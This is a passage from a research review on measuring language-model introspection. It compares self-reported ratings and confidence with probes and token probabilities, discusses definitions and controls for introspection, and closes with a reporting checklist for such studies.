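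In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) found larger differences. They asked eight models to rate states such as happiness and interest from 0 to 9 during conversations, and compared 32,000 ratings with the outputs of *probes*, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity. For happiness, the correlation with the probe was 0.44 for the expected digit, 0.35 for the most likely digit and 0.31 for a digit sampled at temperature 0.8. For interest, the correlations were 0.39, 0.28 and 0.23.

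One kind of report can carry a signal that another lacks. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always gave the same yes-or-no answer when asked whether its computation had changed, but its confidence in that answer separated real changes from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.647.

Someone who wants to know how far users can rely on a reply should score a single sampled number, since that is what users get. The expected value of that number is better for finding out whether the network has the information at all. But the expected value is computed from the network's probabilities, so a good score doesn't show that the model can put the information into words.

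### Where researchers measure the answer's probability

Martorell and Bianchi also found that asking for a rating changed the internal state they wanted to measure. The probe's value after the rating question typically differed by 3.1 standard deviations from its value after the user's ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last reply had just as large an effect. Where ratings and probe values were clearly related, the probe explained 13.6 percent of the variance in ratings when read after the question, but only 2.0 percent when read before it. A report can therefore match the state at the moment of reporting but be only weakly related to the earlier state the researcher wanted to measure.

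Kim and Kang compared how well a model's stated confidence and the probability of its answer's tokens predict correctness, and measured how much the token probabilities depend on context. For five models and four sets of questions, they kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed. They changed only the text before the answer, from the bare question to the prompt that asks for a guess and a probability.

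| Average over 20 combinations | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two signals after the bare question | 0.304 | 0.145 |
| Change in that gap with the other prompt | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Combinations in which the better signal clearly changed | 8 | 8 |

Changing the context shifted the comparison by about as much as the gap the comparison was meant to measure. After the bare question, token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568, below the 0.702 for stated confidence. With the other prompt, they reached 0.757. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so the prompt must have changed their ranking, not just raised all their probabilities.

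Most of this came from the wording of the instruction. Moving the label "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply barely changed the AUROC gap, but adding an instruction to give only a short guess reversed it. Changing how calibration error was estimated moved that gap by at most 0.027. When the models picked a lettered option instead of writing an answer, the AUROC gap moved by 0.043 on average and the better signal never changed.

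These experiments scored both signals against correctness, using models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with checks on larger ones. The choice of distribution matters more for self-reports about output, because the token probability is then the reference. A report of 70 percent would be far too high compared with the average of 0.149 after the bare question, but nearly right compared with the 0.732 after the other prompt.

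### From accuracy to introspection

A report can be accurate without being introspective, and the choice of reference distribution can also decide whether it looks introspective. Suppose a model reports 50 percent for A. An outsider has seen A in 14 of 20 answers from the service at $T = 0.5$ and reports 70 percent. Against the raw distribution, the model's squared error is 0 and the outsider's is 0.04, which looks like privileged access. Against the decoding distribution, the model's error is 0.034 and the outsider's is 0.0002, so the model no longer appears to have privileged access.

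Researchers also disagree about what introspection requires. Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. By this definition, they reject Gemini's account of writing a poem, which included a claim to have read the poem aloud several times, because the account most likely came from human writing about writing. The definition also excludes the habitual report of 95 percent, which would be the same whatever the network computed. But it accepts a report in which a model infers its temperature from its own text, because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the report.

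Song and colleagues object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake up. If the person then correctly says that they have a fever, the report is accurate and has the right cause, but nobody would call it introspection. Song and colleagues propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge.

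Comșa and Shanahan can reply that some philosophers think people learn about their own minds in much the same way as they learn about other people's. Song and colleagues defend the stricter definition mainly on practical grounds. If an outside evaluator could do just as well with the same effort, there is no advantage in asking the model.

Taken literally, the stricter definition gives different results for different reference distributions. For a one-token answer from an open model, an outsider can run the network once and read off the probability, 0.50, exactly. No self-report can be more reliable than that, and producing one takes at least as much computation. To estimate how often the model gives an answer after a page of reasoning, the outsider has to generate many pages, and 20 runs still leave a standard error of about 11 percentage points. A model that could state this frequency equally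 well in a few words would have an advantage over the outsider. Answer frequency is therefore a more promising target for a claim of introspection, although it is harder for the model to report accurately.

The comparison also depends on which methods the outsider is allowed to use. If a company hides its model's probabilities, an outsider can't use the easiest method, which is to read them directly, and the same self-report might then qualify as introspection.

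### Controls for easier explanations

*Can LLMs Introspect?* sets two conditions for introspection, privileged access and *second-order computation*. In second-order computation, the model represents something about its own processing and doesn't merely use that processing to produce an answer. The paper points out that classifying the sentiment of a review also relies on internal activity, and no one calls that introspection.

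The paper tests earlier claims with three controls. One earlier study sorted sentences into two groups by a model's internal activity and found that the model could learn to predict the groups from examples. In the new paper, a simple classifier trained on the words' initial representations, before the network had processed them in context, matched or beat the model, so the task didn't require access to the model's internal activity.

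The second control shuffled the labels used to define the groups. The groups still depended on the model's activity, but no longer on an obvious feature of the sentences, such as whether they described something unethical. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common group.

The third control applies to experiments in which researchers add a concept to a model's internal activity and ask whether the model notices. It adds trials that change only the prompt, telling the model that it is obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these prompt changes as internal changes. They still couldn't tell the two apart when given "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate option. Their earlier success may have come from noticing that something was unusual.

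Studies of probability reports can use the first two controls directly. A classifier that sees only the question could predict how likely the model is to answer A, and the model's self-report should be more accurate than that prediction. Researchers could also give a model arbitrary tendencies that nobody could guess from the question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a similar experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to choose between products using randomly generated weights for features such as price, without showing it the weights. Its reports of the weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights its choices revealed, compared with 0.10 for reports from an untrained copy.

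That design also largely avoids the temperature problem. If each choice is a single token with two options, changing the temperature scales every weight inferred from the choices by the same factor, so the correlation stays the same. The design doesn't settle the second condition, because the model may have learned a fact about its preferences in training and later retrieved it.

Even a report that draws on internal activity may show only a narrow ability. Rubin and colleagues altered one of nine sentences, and a probe on an untrained network identified which one 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent when they shuffled the labels. The architecture itself spreads traces of the change, so a model could report its location without any general ability to inspect its computation. A failure may also reveal little about general ability, because accuracy depended on the layer where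 they made the change. The trained model's accuracy was 89.6 percent for changes at the first layer but 37.7 percent for changes six layers higher.

A fair test of introspection gives an outside predictor the same information as the model. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models used a record of their past behavior to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, and their predictions correlated with the measured rates at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, reached 0.28. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained pairs of models on identical data about one of them, and the other model predicted that model's behavior as well as the model itself did. Without these baselines, models' improvement from records or training could have been mistaken for self-knowledge.

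### What a study should state

Kim and Kang end with a checklist for comparing stated confidence with token probabilities. The checklist includes the full prompt, the exact answer scored, and the rule for judging correctness. A study of a model's self-reports about its output needs a somewhat different list.

| Detail | Example of an adequate statement |
|---|---|
| Event | The model's final answer is A, not "A is correct" or "the next token is A" |
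| Context | The full prompt for the answer and the full prompt for the report, including any reasoning already written |
| Settings | Answers at temperature 1 with no filter; reports at temperature 1, one draw each; the prompt states the answer settings |
| Grouping rule | "A", "(A)" and "Option A" count as the same answer; refusals count as a separate outcome |
| Number of runs | 50 fresh runs per question, with the expected sampling error subtracted from the score |
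| Outside baseline | A constant report, a classifier that sees only the question, and another model with the same information |

The study should also name its scoring rule and publish the individual reports with the full raw distribution or the counts, so that readers can rescore reports about one-token answers at another temperature. For longer answers, the researchers would have to run the model at each temperature they want to make claims about.
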